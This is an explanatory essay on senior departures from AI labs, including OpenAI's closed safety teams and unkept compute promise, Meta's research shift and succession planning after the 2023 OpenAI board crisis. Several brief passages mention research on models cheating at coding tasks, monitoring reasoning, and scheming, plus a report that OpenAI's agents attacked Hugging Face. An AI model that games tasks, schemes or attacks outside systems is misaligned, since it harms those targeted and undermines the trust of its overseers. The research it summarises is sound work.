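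In August 2024 Google rehired Shazeer through the licence-and-hire deal and made him a co-leader of its Gemini models. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*, puts the reported cost at $2.7 billion for Shazeer, key members of his team and the technology. MediaPost's *Google VP Engineering, Gemini Co-Lead Leaves For OpenAI* (2026) calls the deal a "licensing acquisition", a fair name because it fell between a licence and an acquisition. Chang (2026), in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*, reports that Shazeer left Google again in June 2026 to join OpenAI, where he researches methods of building models. Altman wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began and that it "only took 10 years".

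Google therefore kept Shazeer for about 22 months. The whole payment comes to roughly $120 million for each of those months, but that far overstates the price paid for him, because Google also got De Freitas, about 30 other staff and a licence it still holds. Gemini improved a great deal in that time. If Shazeer's judgment made even a small difference to products that earn Google tens of billions of dollars, the deal may have been worth it, but nobody outside Google can work out whether it was.

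The way Google paid may help explain why Shazeer could leave so soon. Much of the money reportedly went to Character.AI's shareholders, including him, for shares they already owned, so it gave him no reason to stay. Google presumably gave him new equity as well, but OpenAI could have replaced it.

### What separated the labs that recovered

Four things seem to have mattered for the organisations that lost their founders or teams: money, access to compute, a senior technical leader who stayed, and a product with revenue.

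| Organisation | Money | Compute | Technical leader who stayed | Product with revenue | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2021 | Yes | Yes, from Microsoft | Yes | Only just launched | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Thinking Machines, 2026 | Yes | Uncertain | Yes | Small | A first model, but more departures |
| xAI, 2026 | Yes | More than it used | No co-founder but Musk | Yes | Part of SpaceX, which bought Cursor to catch up |
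| Inflection, 2024 | Some | Not public | No | Very little | A different, smaller business |
| Character.AI, 2024 | Yes | Too little for the largest models | No | Yes | An app company |
| Windsurf, 2025 | Yes | Relied mostly on others' models | No | Yes | Sold within three days |

OpenAI is the only organisation in the table that clearly recovered as a frontier lab. It had money, compute and technical leaders, and its main product came later. xAI had far more money and compute, as well as a product, but its owner still said it had fallen behind. Revenue kept Character.AI going after its founders left and made Windsurf worth buying, but neither went on to train its own frontier models. On this reading, the technical leader matters most, because money and chips are of limited use without someone who knows which experiments to run.

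The inference is very weak because there are only six cases, while four factors that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways. Anyone who chooses the factors after seeing the outcomes, as here, can nearly always find some that fit. The cases are also the famous ones, and a lab that lost a team and replaced it would have attracted little attention, so the true rate of recovery may be higher than in the table.

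Poor prospects may also have caused the departures rather than resulted from them, since the founders of all three start-ups had reason to doubt that they could keep up with much richer competitors. xAI, too, may have lost its founders because it was struggling. The exits also differed in size. OpenAI kept about two-thirds of the team that had scaled up GPT-3, whereas Inflection lost nearly everyone. A new funding round or another departure could still move Thinking Machines from one group to the other.

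The pattern is older than AI. In 1957 eight scientists and engineers at Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory in California grew tired of the erratic management of William Shockley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor. They first asked the laboratory's backer, Arnold Beckman, to put someone else in charge, but Beckman stood by Shockley. They then looked for an employer that would hire them as a group. Arthur Rock, a young banker, persuaded them to start a company instead and found them about $1.4 million from Fairchild Camera and Instrument. Shockley still had money, equipment and a great scientific reputation, but he never rebuilt a comparable team, and Beckman sold the loss-making laboratory in 1960. The new company, Fairchild Semiconductor, developed the first practical integrated circuit. Its parent soon used an option to buy out the eight, and they began to leave, including Robert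 Noyce and Gordon Moore, who left in 1968 to found Intel.

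## How departures change what a lab researches

A lab can replace a departed leader and still drop the research that person led. In May 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and disbanded the team the same week. The departures seem to have caused the disbanding, although OpenAI may already have turned away from the team's work.

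### Three explanations for an abandoned programme

A research programme needs someone senior enough to secure staff and compute for it, and when that person leaves, those resources may go to other projects. Alternatively, managers may first decide that the work matters less and cut it, prompting its leader to resign. Finally, a shared pressure, such as a shortage of money or a competitor's success, may both shrink the programme and give its leader reasons to leave.

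What would have saved the programme depends on which explanation is right. If it was cut because its leader was no longer there to defend it, a large bonus that kept the leader might have been enough. If the lab changed its plans, the same bonus would have kept the leader but not the programme. If one pressure caused both the departure and the cut, even reversing the cut might not have helped for long, because the pressure would soon have led to another.

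A resignation can't have caused cuts that came before it, unless the leader had already lost influence. Cuts that came afterwards are harder to interpret, since managers may delay an unpopular reorganisation until someone leaves. Dates alone can't separate a change of plan from a shared pressure, because managers usually change plans for a reason. If the lab's other long-term projects all shrank at the same time, the lab was probably under pressure rather than losing faith in one subject.

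### Superalignment and its promised compute

OpenAI's safety teams differ in whether the leader or the team went first.

| OpenAI team | When its leaders left | When the team ended |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, May 2024 | May 2024, days later |
| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage, October 2024 | Announced at the same time |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam, July 2026 | Early 2026, about five months before |
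| Preparedness | Two heads moved on, in 2024 and 2025 | Reportedly July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

OpenAI launched the Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never got close to that amount. It drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra chips between budget rounds, called "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions.

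A *New Yorker* investigation later put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That figure isn't directly comparable with the promised 20 per cent, because OpenAI had promised a fixed amount, a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 5 per cent each year or very little before the final year.

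If the promise meant 5 per cent a year and OpenAI's total compute then doubled, the team would have been owed only 2.5 per cent of the new total each year. A team with 1 to 2 per cent would then have received between 40 and 80 per cent of what it was owed. OpenAI would still have broken its promise, but by less than "1 per cent instead of 20" suggests. OpenAI has not published the totals needed to check. The vagueness also hurt the team, because without a figure for the current year it could hardly prove that managers had missed one.

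Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, reported that Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage had already worsened after the failed dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work after the dismissal, and people familiar with the team said he no longer helped direct it. They also described him as the only member with enough political standing to argue successfully for compute. If they are right, the team lost its defender six months before he resigned.

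Another of Kahn's sources disagreed, saying the shortages had troubled the team from the beginning. Sutskever was still OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in the team's first months, so if this source is right, even a powerful defender could not get the promised chips. Both accounts could be true, since a shortage can start early and then get worse. The crisis that cost Sutskever his influence also removed Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley from the board, so his absence may not explain all of the change.

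Leike's resignation fits much better with a change of plan that was already under way at OpenAI. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He left because of the shortage, so his exit cannot have caused it, though it removed the team's last leader. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team's work into its broader research.

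Some of that work soon continued at Anthropic, which Leike joined before the end of May to lead a team on similar problems. OpenAI gave its alignment research to John Schulman, but he left for Anthropic in August. Fortune (2024) named seven other safety researchers who had left by then. Many of the people who were supposed to continue the work in other teams had gone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April, estimated that OpenAI's staff working on the safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 people to about 16. He had quit in protest and could no longer count staff from inside the company, but the named departures make a large fall plausible.

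### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. In October 2024 he announced that he was leaving to work independently and publish more freely, and that the team would close. Its economic researchers moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and the others joined various teams. Because Brundage announced both changes together, their timing doesn't show whether his departure led OpenAI to close the team or OpenAI had already lost interest in it.

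For Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, the order was clear. She testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that OpenAI told her it would dissolve the team and let its members look for other jobs in the company. She found none that offered the work she wanted, so she left, according to Piedmont Exedra. That work included the danger that a few companies might come to control most of the world's AI capability. She doubted that OpenAI could achieve its mission if nobody did it. (The same article dates the end of Superalignment to late 2024 as well, but reports from that May show that it had already closed.)

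Campbell also said that colleagues commonly talked about AGI and safety when she joined OpenAI, but that "over time it became more like a product-focused organization", as NeuronFeed quotes her. As an example, she said Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, and one early release by a partner cannot establish a trend, but her description of the company's priorities agrees with the one Leike wrote two years earlier.

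Asked under cross-examination about the huge amounts of compute that AI development requires, Campbell accepted that commercial products need it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman told the same jury that becoming a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money. If Altman is right, OpenAI had to sell products to afford frontier research, and that need would have left fewer resources for long-term teams whoever led them. If Campbell is right, the company had a choice, but it never tried to pursue its mission with less compute, so nobody knows how that would have gone.

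Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI closed the team early in 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Joshua Achiam, the team's leader, stayed on as "chief futurist", so the closure did not result from his leaving the company.

How much safety research ended when OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team depends on what the team did. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the team worked to keep the company's systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Another version of the article, quoted on Ftrain, says the team was meant to explain the company's mission to the public and to employees. Platformer also says the team promoted the mission. If so, its seven members could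 not have replaced the 25 people on Superalignment who researched how to control a superintelligence, although Gizmodo treats the team as Superalignment's apparent successor. The closure is therefore weak evidence of a cut in technical safety research.

### The reorganisation of July 2026

Achiam told colleagues in early July 2026 that he would leave OpenAI after nine years. He is probably the senior safety and policy executive whose last day, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports, was 24 July. That same week Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had helped write the American government's AI plan, joined to run a new strategic futures team. *OpenAI权力洗牌* (徐, 2026) reports that this team covers relations with governments as well as internal questions, such as what limits to put on models that improve themselves. OpenAI still employed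 people to think about the long-term consequences of AI, but under a policy specialist instead of a safety researcher. 徐 also cites observers who see the two moves as a sign that safety idealists are losing influence, though one departure and one arrival are weak evidence for that.

A few days later Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving too. Zeff reported in WIRED that Heidecke's exit followed a reorganisation that put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote to staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, as Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*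 (2026) also reports.

The order of events suggests that the plan changed first and Heidecke then resigned, although Chen may have designed the new structure knowing that Heidecke would leave. Chen's reason is sensible, because a safety team that first sees a model just before launch can change little about it. The drawback is that the person responsible for safety also answers for research progress. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader once before in the previous two years.

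OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, continued after its first two heads left the role. Aleksander Madry moved to other research in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025. OpenAI hired a new head in early 2026. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

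Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, but they disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. Constantin's stronger point is that no single team now sees all the risks together. That could matter if a model were moderately dangerous in several ways at once, with each danger just below the level that would worry a specialist. But specialists understand their own subjects better than a general team would.

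Commercial leaders also left OpenAI that summer, including the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the changes to strategy and reports that Greg Brockman wanted a leadership team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026) also describes the Preparedness changes as part of a restructuring. The exits spanned so many departments that they seem to reflect competition with Anthropic before a stock market listing more than a decision aimed at safety research.

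Research can also change direction for reasons other than departures. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* reports that OpenAI froze or slowed some research and strengthened its monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anyone who looked only at the resignations around that time could easily have attributed the change to them.

### What OpenAI published after the teams closed

Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's resignation by promising "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. They put more weight on studying models under development than on theories about future ones. OpenAI's publications since then largely match that description.

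Before it closed, the Superalignment team tested whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. In June and July 2024, after the team closed, OpenAI released three papers co-authored by Leike, on finding interpretable features inside GPT-4, on a model that spots errors in ChatGPT's code, and on training models to write solutions that are easier to check. These papers were the old team's work appearing late, so a count of papers from that summer would not have shown a change in OpenAI's research.

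Later papers came from other groups. In December 2024 OpenAI described training its reasoning models to consider written safety rules before they answer. A March 2025 paper examined how to use a model's reasoning to catch it cheating at coding tasks, and another in June studied why training a model on bad answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave in others. That September OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training that reduces scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

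OpenAI continued safety research, but most of this work concerns models it was already building. The paper on cheating stays close to the question Superalignment began with, since it used the weaker GPT-4o to monitor a stronger reasoning model. The papers do not show how much compute this work received, and Leike had complained about compute.

### Jerry Tworek and the competition for compute

OpenAI also refused compute to researchers outside safety. In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, a *Financial Times* report from early 2026, people close to the company said that researchers apply to top executives for computing credits, and that those who did not work on large language models were often turned down or got too little to test their ideas. The teams behind the video model Sora and the image model DALL-E felt neglected. Over the previous year, OpenAI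 had wound down other projects unrelated to language models.

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data without losing what they already know. According to the same report, OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for compute and staff, which led to a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Tworek left in January 2026, and within weeks The Information reported that he was seeking money for a start-up to pursue this kind of research.

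The refusals came before the departures, so the programme did not collapse because it had lost a defender. Altman sent staff a "code red" memo about improving ChatGPT in December 2025, according to Dataconomy, but some of the other projects had already ended by then. Competition for users therefore seems to have shaped OpenAI's research for at least a year. Chen replied that the company remained committed to long-term foundational research, and that putting research into products speeds up feedback and makes the science more rigorous. Research that can become part of ChatGPT may benefit in this way, but the argument offers little to a researcher whose idea needs years of work before anyone can use it.

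### Yann LeCun and Meta's research group

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded Facebook's AI research group, FAIR, in 2013. It published most of its work openly and let researchers choose long-term subjects. LeCun doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. He favours world models, which learn how the physical world behaves, for instance from video, and can then predict the results of an action.

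| Date | Event at Meta |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | LeCun gives up managing FAIR and becomes chief AI scientist |
| April 2025 | Meta releases Llama 4, a language model that disappoints many developers |
| May 2025 | Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, leaves |
| June 2025 | FAIR releases V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on video; Meta sets up Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang |
| October 2025 | Meta cuts about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR, and spares its new team for frontier models |
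| November 2025 | LeCun announces that he will leave to start a company |

Meta changed direction several months before LeCun announced his departure. He had stopped managing FAIR seven years earlier, and it was Pineau who fought for its budget each quarter. She left in May, before the largest cuts, so the programme may have lost its defender six months before its most famous member left. But even if Pineau had stayed, Llama 4's poor reception and competitors' success would have given Mark Zuckerberg a reason to concentrate on language models. That pressure most easily explains the change of direction, the cuts and the departures.

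Meta kept FAIR as a unit of Superintelligence Labs, under Rob Fergus, who helped found it. LeCun left and took his research programme to his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build world models. World models probably have more dedicated funding now than they would have had at Meta, which was preoccupied with catching up on chatbots. LeCun could raise the money because investors would back him on his reputation, an option most researchers do not have when their projects lose funding. Meta has not disclosed how much compute it still gives to world models.

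### John Jumper's move to Anthropic

John Jumper led the Google DeepMind team that built AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis for that work. Southern reported Jumper's move to Anthropic in June 2026.

None of the three explanations fits well, because there is no clear sign that Google dropped Jumper's research. The most famous version of AlphaFold dates from 2020, and its successor, AlphaFold 3, came out two years before he left. Biologists can still use the published structures and software. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that Alphabet set up in 2021, develops drugs with related methods. Google has lost whatever Jumper would have worked on next, but that loss leaves no cancelled project for outsiders to find.

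It is just as hard to tell what research Jumper brought to Anthropic, because little about his work there is public. The company had already launched a version of Claude for life scientists in October 2025, so more biology research would not by itself show that hiring him had changed its direction. A project to predict molecular structures with a specialised model would be better evidence, since Anthropic has built its business on general language models.

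### The Claude Code departures

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, lost three prominent staff in about a week in autumn 2026. TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* gives the dates. Anthony Morris, who created the desktop version, left on 23 October. Thariq Shihipar, a core engineer, announced the next day that he was leaving. Cat Wu, the head of product, left on 30 October and said on 5 November that she was joining OpenAI.

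All three spoke warmly of Anthropic and gave no specific reason for leaving. Shihipar planned to rest first. People rarely criticise a former employer in a farewell message, especially one in which they probably hold shares, so the warm words are weak evidence of how they felt. But the product was selling very well, at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year in February, and nothing suggests that Anthropic was cutting it.

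Boris Cherny, the engineer who built the first prototype of Claude Code and knew the tool best, stayed. He and Wu had left for Cursor, a rival coding company, in July 2025 but returned after two weeks. The three who left in 2026 worked on product and engineering, so their departures affect Claude Code's future development more than what Anthropic's scientists study.

OpenAI and Anthropic were already building similar products before Wu left Anthropic to manage OpenAI's core products, because both companies wanted the same business customers. OpenAI had combined ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer services under one product team in May. By late September, Codex and a related tool for office work had over 35 million weekly users. That same month, Anthropic had merged Claude's chat with its own office tool. What OpenAI does next with its core products may therefore not be a result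 of Wu's move.

### Labs that kept releasing leading models

The labs that lost the most senior people had not fallen behind in November 2026, which suggests that the losses did not do serious damage. Business Insider counted 12 OpenAI executives who left or stepped back in the first eight months of the year, according to 凤凰网's *又一顶级华人研究员离职！人效比只有Anthropic一半，OpenAI后院起火* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on nine of the 15 tests in OpenAI's own comparison and came second in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Google had lost Shazeer, Jumper and Jeff Dean since June, and its Gemini 4 Neon came third in the same ranking, about a point behind Astra.

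Some early users were much less impressed with Astra. Theo Browne, a software developer, had it spend seven days trying to make a compiler faster, but the compiler ended up 56 per cent slower. 凤凰网 connects such complaints with low morale and departures at OpenAI. But some of the departures it names came only weeks before the release or around the same time, too late to have made much difference to the model.

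That delay also weakens the evidence on the other side. A lab plans and trains a large model over many months, so a model released in November may reflect a good deal of work by someone who left in June. Any loss from the departure should appear in later models.

Release dates and rankings are also poor evidence of whether a lab's research has changed. OpenAI could keep releasing leading models while abandoning research on superintelligence or continual learning, and cutting that research might even help it release them sooner. Steady releases are still good evidence that a lab can survive losing its leaders.

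### How to measure a change of direction

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research compute | How highly the lab ranks the work | Labs rarely publish it, and the total keeps growing |
| Number of people on the subject | Whether reassigned staff continue the work | A new job title may hide a change of subject |
| Publications on the subject | What the lab has finished | Papers appear months late, and labs keep some work secret |
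| Release dates of new models | Whether the lab can still build them | They do not reflect long-term research |

The share of compute each team gets comes closest to showing a lab's priorities, but the amount is needed too. If a team's compute grows from 2 units to 3 while the lab's total grows from 100 to 300, the team can run 50 per cent more experiments, yet its share has fallen from 2 per cent to 1. Managers can truthfully say that they increased the team's resources even though it has become less of a priority. It would also help to know what proportion of compute requests managers grant, since a team can get a small share because it asked for little.

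A safety team's size should be compared with that of the rest of the research staff. OpenAI grew from about 4,500 people in March 2026 to about 8,000 in October, according to 凤凰网, and most of the new staff work in sales, delivery and business services. As a share of all staff, nearly every research team would therefore appear to have shrunk.

In a fair study, researchers would choose the subject, dates and measures before looking at the results. They would start the study period well before the resignation, because some leaders lose influence before they resign, as Sutskever did. They would also compare each programme with similar ones whose leaders stayed, using the method of the studies of sudden deaths. They would follow people to their new employers too, because when a programme closes at one lab and reopens at another, the first lab loses the work but the field doesn't necessarily slow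 down.

Measuring the effect on Superalignment's research would mean finding out how many of the 25 reassigned researchers were still studying the control of superhuman systems a year later, at OpenAI or elsewhere, and with how much compute. Outsiders could trace most of the researchers through their papers and public profiles, but only the labs could supply the compute figures.

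## How a lab can prepare to lose its leaders and researchers

A lab can't make people stay, but its directors can decide in advance who would replace a departing leader, and its managers can make sure more than one person knows how to do each important job. Most of the advice to boards draws on OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. That failure shows what went wrong more clearly than what would have worked, and most of these measures remain untested at an AI lab.

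### A successor who will defend the decision

OpenAI had two interim chief executives in three days. Within two days of her appointment, Mira Murati was working to bring Altman back. The board then chose Emmett Shear, an outsider whom few researchers had reason to follow.

A board that may have to dismiss its chief executive therefore needs to know that its chosen successor will take the job, can defend the decision to staff and has the researchers' respect. Helen Toner's account suggests that Murati had doubts about taking the post, which the board might have discovered by talking with her for longer before the vote.

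A chief executive may treat a named successor as a rival, and colleagues the board passed over may leave. The board can reduce both risks by naming only an emergency successor, who would run the lab for a few months while the board searched for a permanent replacement. An outside director could fill this role and, after a dismissal, would already know the board's reasons, though few could lead a frontier lab for long.

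### Reasons that staff can check

OpenAI's directors accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving an example. Governance lawyers writing in LegalTech News argue that the lack of explanation left employees and investors fearful and doubtful, while Altman's side took control of the story on social media. Even Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, testified at the trial that the board's process was not transparent and could not be trusted (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

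Before voting to remove a leader, directors could write a page or two for staff and investors that explains what happened, how they know and why it stops them from doing their job. Writing it would also help them notice claims that nobody had checked. The document could, however, lead to a defamation suit or expose whoever supplied the evidence.

OpenAI's directors had at least one example they could have shared with employees without exposing anyone. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and that this did not surprise her because she was used to the board knowing little. The example might not have persuaded many employees, since ChatGPT had made their company famous and their shares valuable, but it would have given them something to consider besides the risk of the company collapsing.

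### Contact with the investor and the staff

Microsoft had minutes' notice of Sam Altman's dismissal, and two days later it offered jobs to OpenAI's whole staff. The Belgian directors' institute GUBERNA recommends in *The OpenAI saga* that a board's chair keep in regular contact with shareholders. Through such contact, the directors might have learned what Microsoft would do in a crisis. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he wanted Altman and Greg Brockman to join Microsoft instead of starting a competitor. He hoped to "hang onto the band that created all this technology", according to Field and Lopatto (2026). If the directors had understood this, they could have tried to reassure him about Microsoft's access to the technology before he made his offer.

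But an investor who expects to hear about decisions early may come to expect a veto. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she found "terrifying". A board can reduce this risk by telling the investor after the vote but some hours before the announcement, so that it has time to answer the investor's questions without asking for permission.

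The directors also knew too little about the staff. Ilya Sutskever testified that he saw Tasha McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met and had not dealt with Toner very often in 2023. Directors could meet senior managers and researchers regularly without the chief executive present. This takes time and may annoy the chief executive, but staff are more likely to believe directors they have met. In March 2024 OpenAI's new board set up an anonymous hotline for staff, which can bring complaints to directors but does little to help staff get to know them.

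### Independent advice and a plan for 48 hours

The lawyers writing in LegalTech News could not tell whether OpenAI's board had consulted anyone. Sutskever has since testified that the board had legal advice but that it was poor, so hiring a lawyer is not enough. The lawyer needs experience of contested dismissals and should not work for the company's managers. Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, for example, witnessed one of the disputes with Altman. Delaware's courts also look favourably on boards that consult competent, independent advisers. The LegalTech News lawyers earn their living from such advice, but Sutskever's description of a rushed and inexperienced board supports their view.

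OpenAI's announcement attracted even more attention because it came on a quiet Friday before a holiday week, although companies often release bad news on Fridays to limit coverage. With a plan for the first two days, the directors would have had steps to follow at each stage.

| When | What happened in 2023 | What a prepared board could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | Microsoft got a few minutes' notice | Explain the decision to the investor and ask how it will respond |
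| Friday afternoon | The board issued a short statement | Send staff the written reasons and have the successor take questions |
| Friday evening | Three senior researchers resigned | Speak to the researchers whom others would follow |
| Saturday | Directors considered merging with Anthropic | Ask the buyers in the pending share sale to commit to it |
| Sunday | The board changed interim chief executives, and Microsoft offered jobs to all | Follow terms, agreed beforehand, for any return of the chief executive |

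Saving the share sale might have helped the board more than any speech. In the earlier illustrative example, saving the sale doubled the number of colleagues an employee had to expect to leave before leaving became the better choice. The directors could not have forced Thrive Capital, the fund leading the sale, to buy, but they could have asked what it needed to hear from them to go ahead.

### The danger of warning the chief executive

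The main objection to all this preparation is that Altman would have found out. If each person the board consults has a 10 per cent chance of leaking the secret, the chance of a leak is 27 per cent with three people and 72 per cent with a dozen. OpenAI's directors also had no votes to spare, so Altman needed to change only one director's mind.

The board could have done much of its checking openly, long before anyone proposed a dismissal. David Schizer, the nonprofit expert whom Elon Musk's lawyers hired, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a board's most important duties, according to The Mendocino Voice. If outside reviewers interviewed a dozen executives about the chief executive every year, another round would alarm nobody. Some executives would hold back for fear that their boss would learn what they said, but the board would still have heard from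 several people directly instead of relying on screenshots from one.

The directors then need to consult only a few people in secret, mainly an independent lawyer and the intended successor. They can tell the investor after they have voted, and give staff the written reasons as soon as the chief executive knows. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to interview a dozen executives in the week before a vote, but it has little force against most of the other measures. A larger board with a clear majority could also survive a leak that would have defeated OpenAI's directors.

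Directors could instead put the chief executive on paid leave while they investigate. This would give them a chance to answer the accusations, and WilmerHale faulted OpenAI's board for not allowing that. But staff might revolt against a suspension as readily as against a dismissal, and the chief executive would have weeks to organise support.

### What the participants and the lawyers concluded

Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024), an objection that no checklist could satisfy. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board in the settlement, replied in the same magazine that WilmerHale had examined the affair thoroughly and that they had found Altman forthcoming. Their board sought to govern better through new guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and the hotline.

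Murati, however, testified that the problems with Altman persisted after his return. She said he put off or avoided controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear. Taylor and Summers may still be right about their own dealings with him, since a chief executive can be franker with directors than with subordinates.

Governance lawyers put more weight on who sat on the board. LegalTech News complained that none of the directors represented investors and that few had experience governing a large organisation. It advised readers "not to confuse legal control with actual power". GUBERNA likewise recommends checking regularly whether directors have the right expertise. It wrongly lists Adam D'Angelo among those who left the board, but this doesn't affect its advice. Even in the first days, experts disagreed about whether OpenAI's structure could ever have worked. Jason Schloetzer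 of Georgetown University told Fortune (2023) that the nonprofit made sense for OpenAI's strategy, but that the pressure to make money from the technology was perhaps "just too great".

Putting investors on the board would probably have prevented the crisis by preventing the dismissal. That would solve the investors' problem but give up some of the independence that the nonprofit board existed to protect. Better procedures would keep that independence and might have helped the directors get through the weekend. They would help much less if a board wanted to stop something that staff and investors both wanted for years. Toner and McCauley's case for outside regulation is strongest in that situation.

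### Sharing what researchers know

Labs publish little about how they spread knowledge among their staff. The evidence for spreading it comes mostly from other workplaces and from a few well-documented losses.

A lab can give each major project two leaders, either of whom could run it and argue for its compute. The second leader has to work closely with the team before the first one leaves, to build the shared experience that Jaravel and colleagues found so valuable. The lab pays two senior salaries and may make decisions more slowly. But this offers little protection if both leaders have the same grievance. Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned within hours of each other.

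Keeping written records is a cheaper way to prepare for departures. The most useful records cover what people seldom write down, such as why a team changed a setting halfway through a training run, or which ideas failed and at what scale. Good records might have saved OpenAI some of the work of rebuilding its training software after Anthropic's founders left.

If 200 researchers spend 5 per cent of their time keeping records, the lab loses the work of ten people. The records also make researchers easier to replace, which weakens their position in pay negotiations, so managers need to reward them for writing things down. Because documents are easier to copy than memories, a lab has good reason to restrict access to its most sensitive files, but if only three people can open a file, it is of little use once they have all left.

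The most valuable know-how may be the ability to lead a large training run. Suppose each person who can do this has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. If people leave independently, a lab with two such people has a 4 per cent chance of losing both, and a lab with three has a less than 1 per cent chance of losing them all. But colleagues sometimes leave together. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the whole group leaves at once, the risk for a lab with three rises to nearly 6 per cent, and adding a fourth person only lowers it to about 5 per cent. Once a lab has a few such people, it gains more from preventing a joint exit than from training another.

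Open-source software offers some evidence of what happens when key people leave without deputies to replace them. Guilherme Avelino and colleagues (2019) studied 1,932 popular projects and found that 16 per cent had lost all the developers they most depended on. Of those, 41 per cent survived by attracting new ones. A lab can pay for replacements, so it should do better than a volunteer project, but its work is harder for outsiders to learn.

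American regulators have long encouraged banks to make staff in sensitive posts take two weeks' leave in a row, so that someone else does the job and may notice any fraud. A lab could use the same practice to find tasks that depend on one person, for example by sending the leader of a small training run on leave and seeing what the rest of the team cannot do.

### Safety duties that stay with the post

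The Superalignment team may have lost compute because Sutskever was no longer there to argue for it. A lab can reduce this risk by assigning each safety duty to a role and recording the staff, compute and access that come with it, so that a successor inherits them. It can also name a deputy for contact with outside evaluators. A deputy could have kept up Tomek Korbak's contact with METR after OpenAI dismissed him.

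Published safety rules cover part of this preparation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan took over the post from Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder, in October 2024. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, developers should assign responsibility for severe risks and provide enough people, money and compute to manage them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the internal governance behind their safety frameworks. Neither the code nor the law requires developers to name a successor or deputy.

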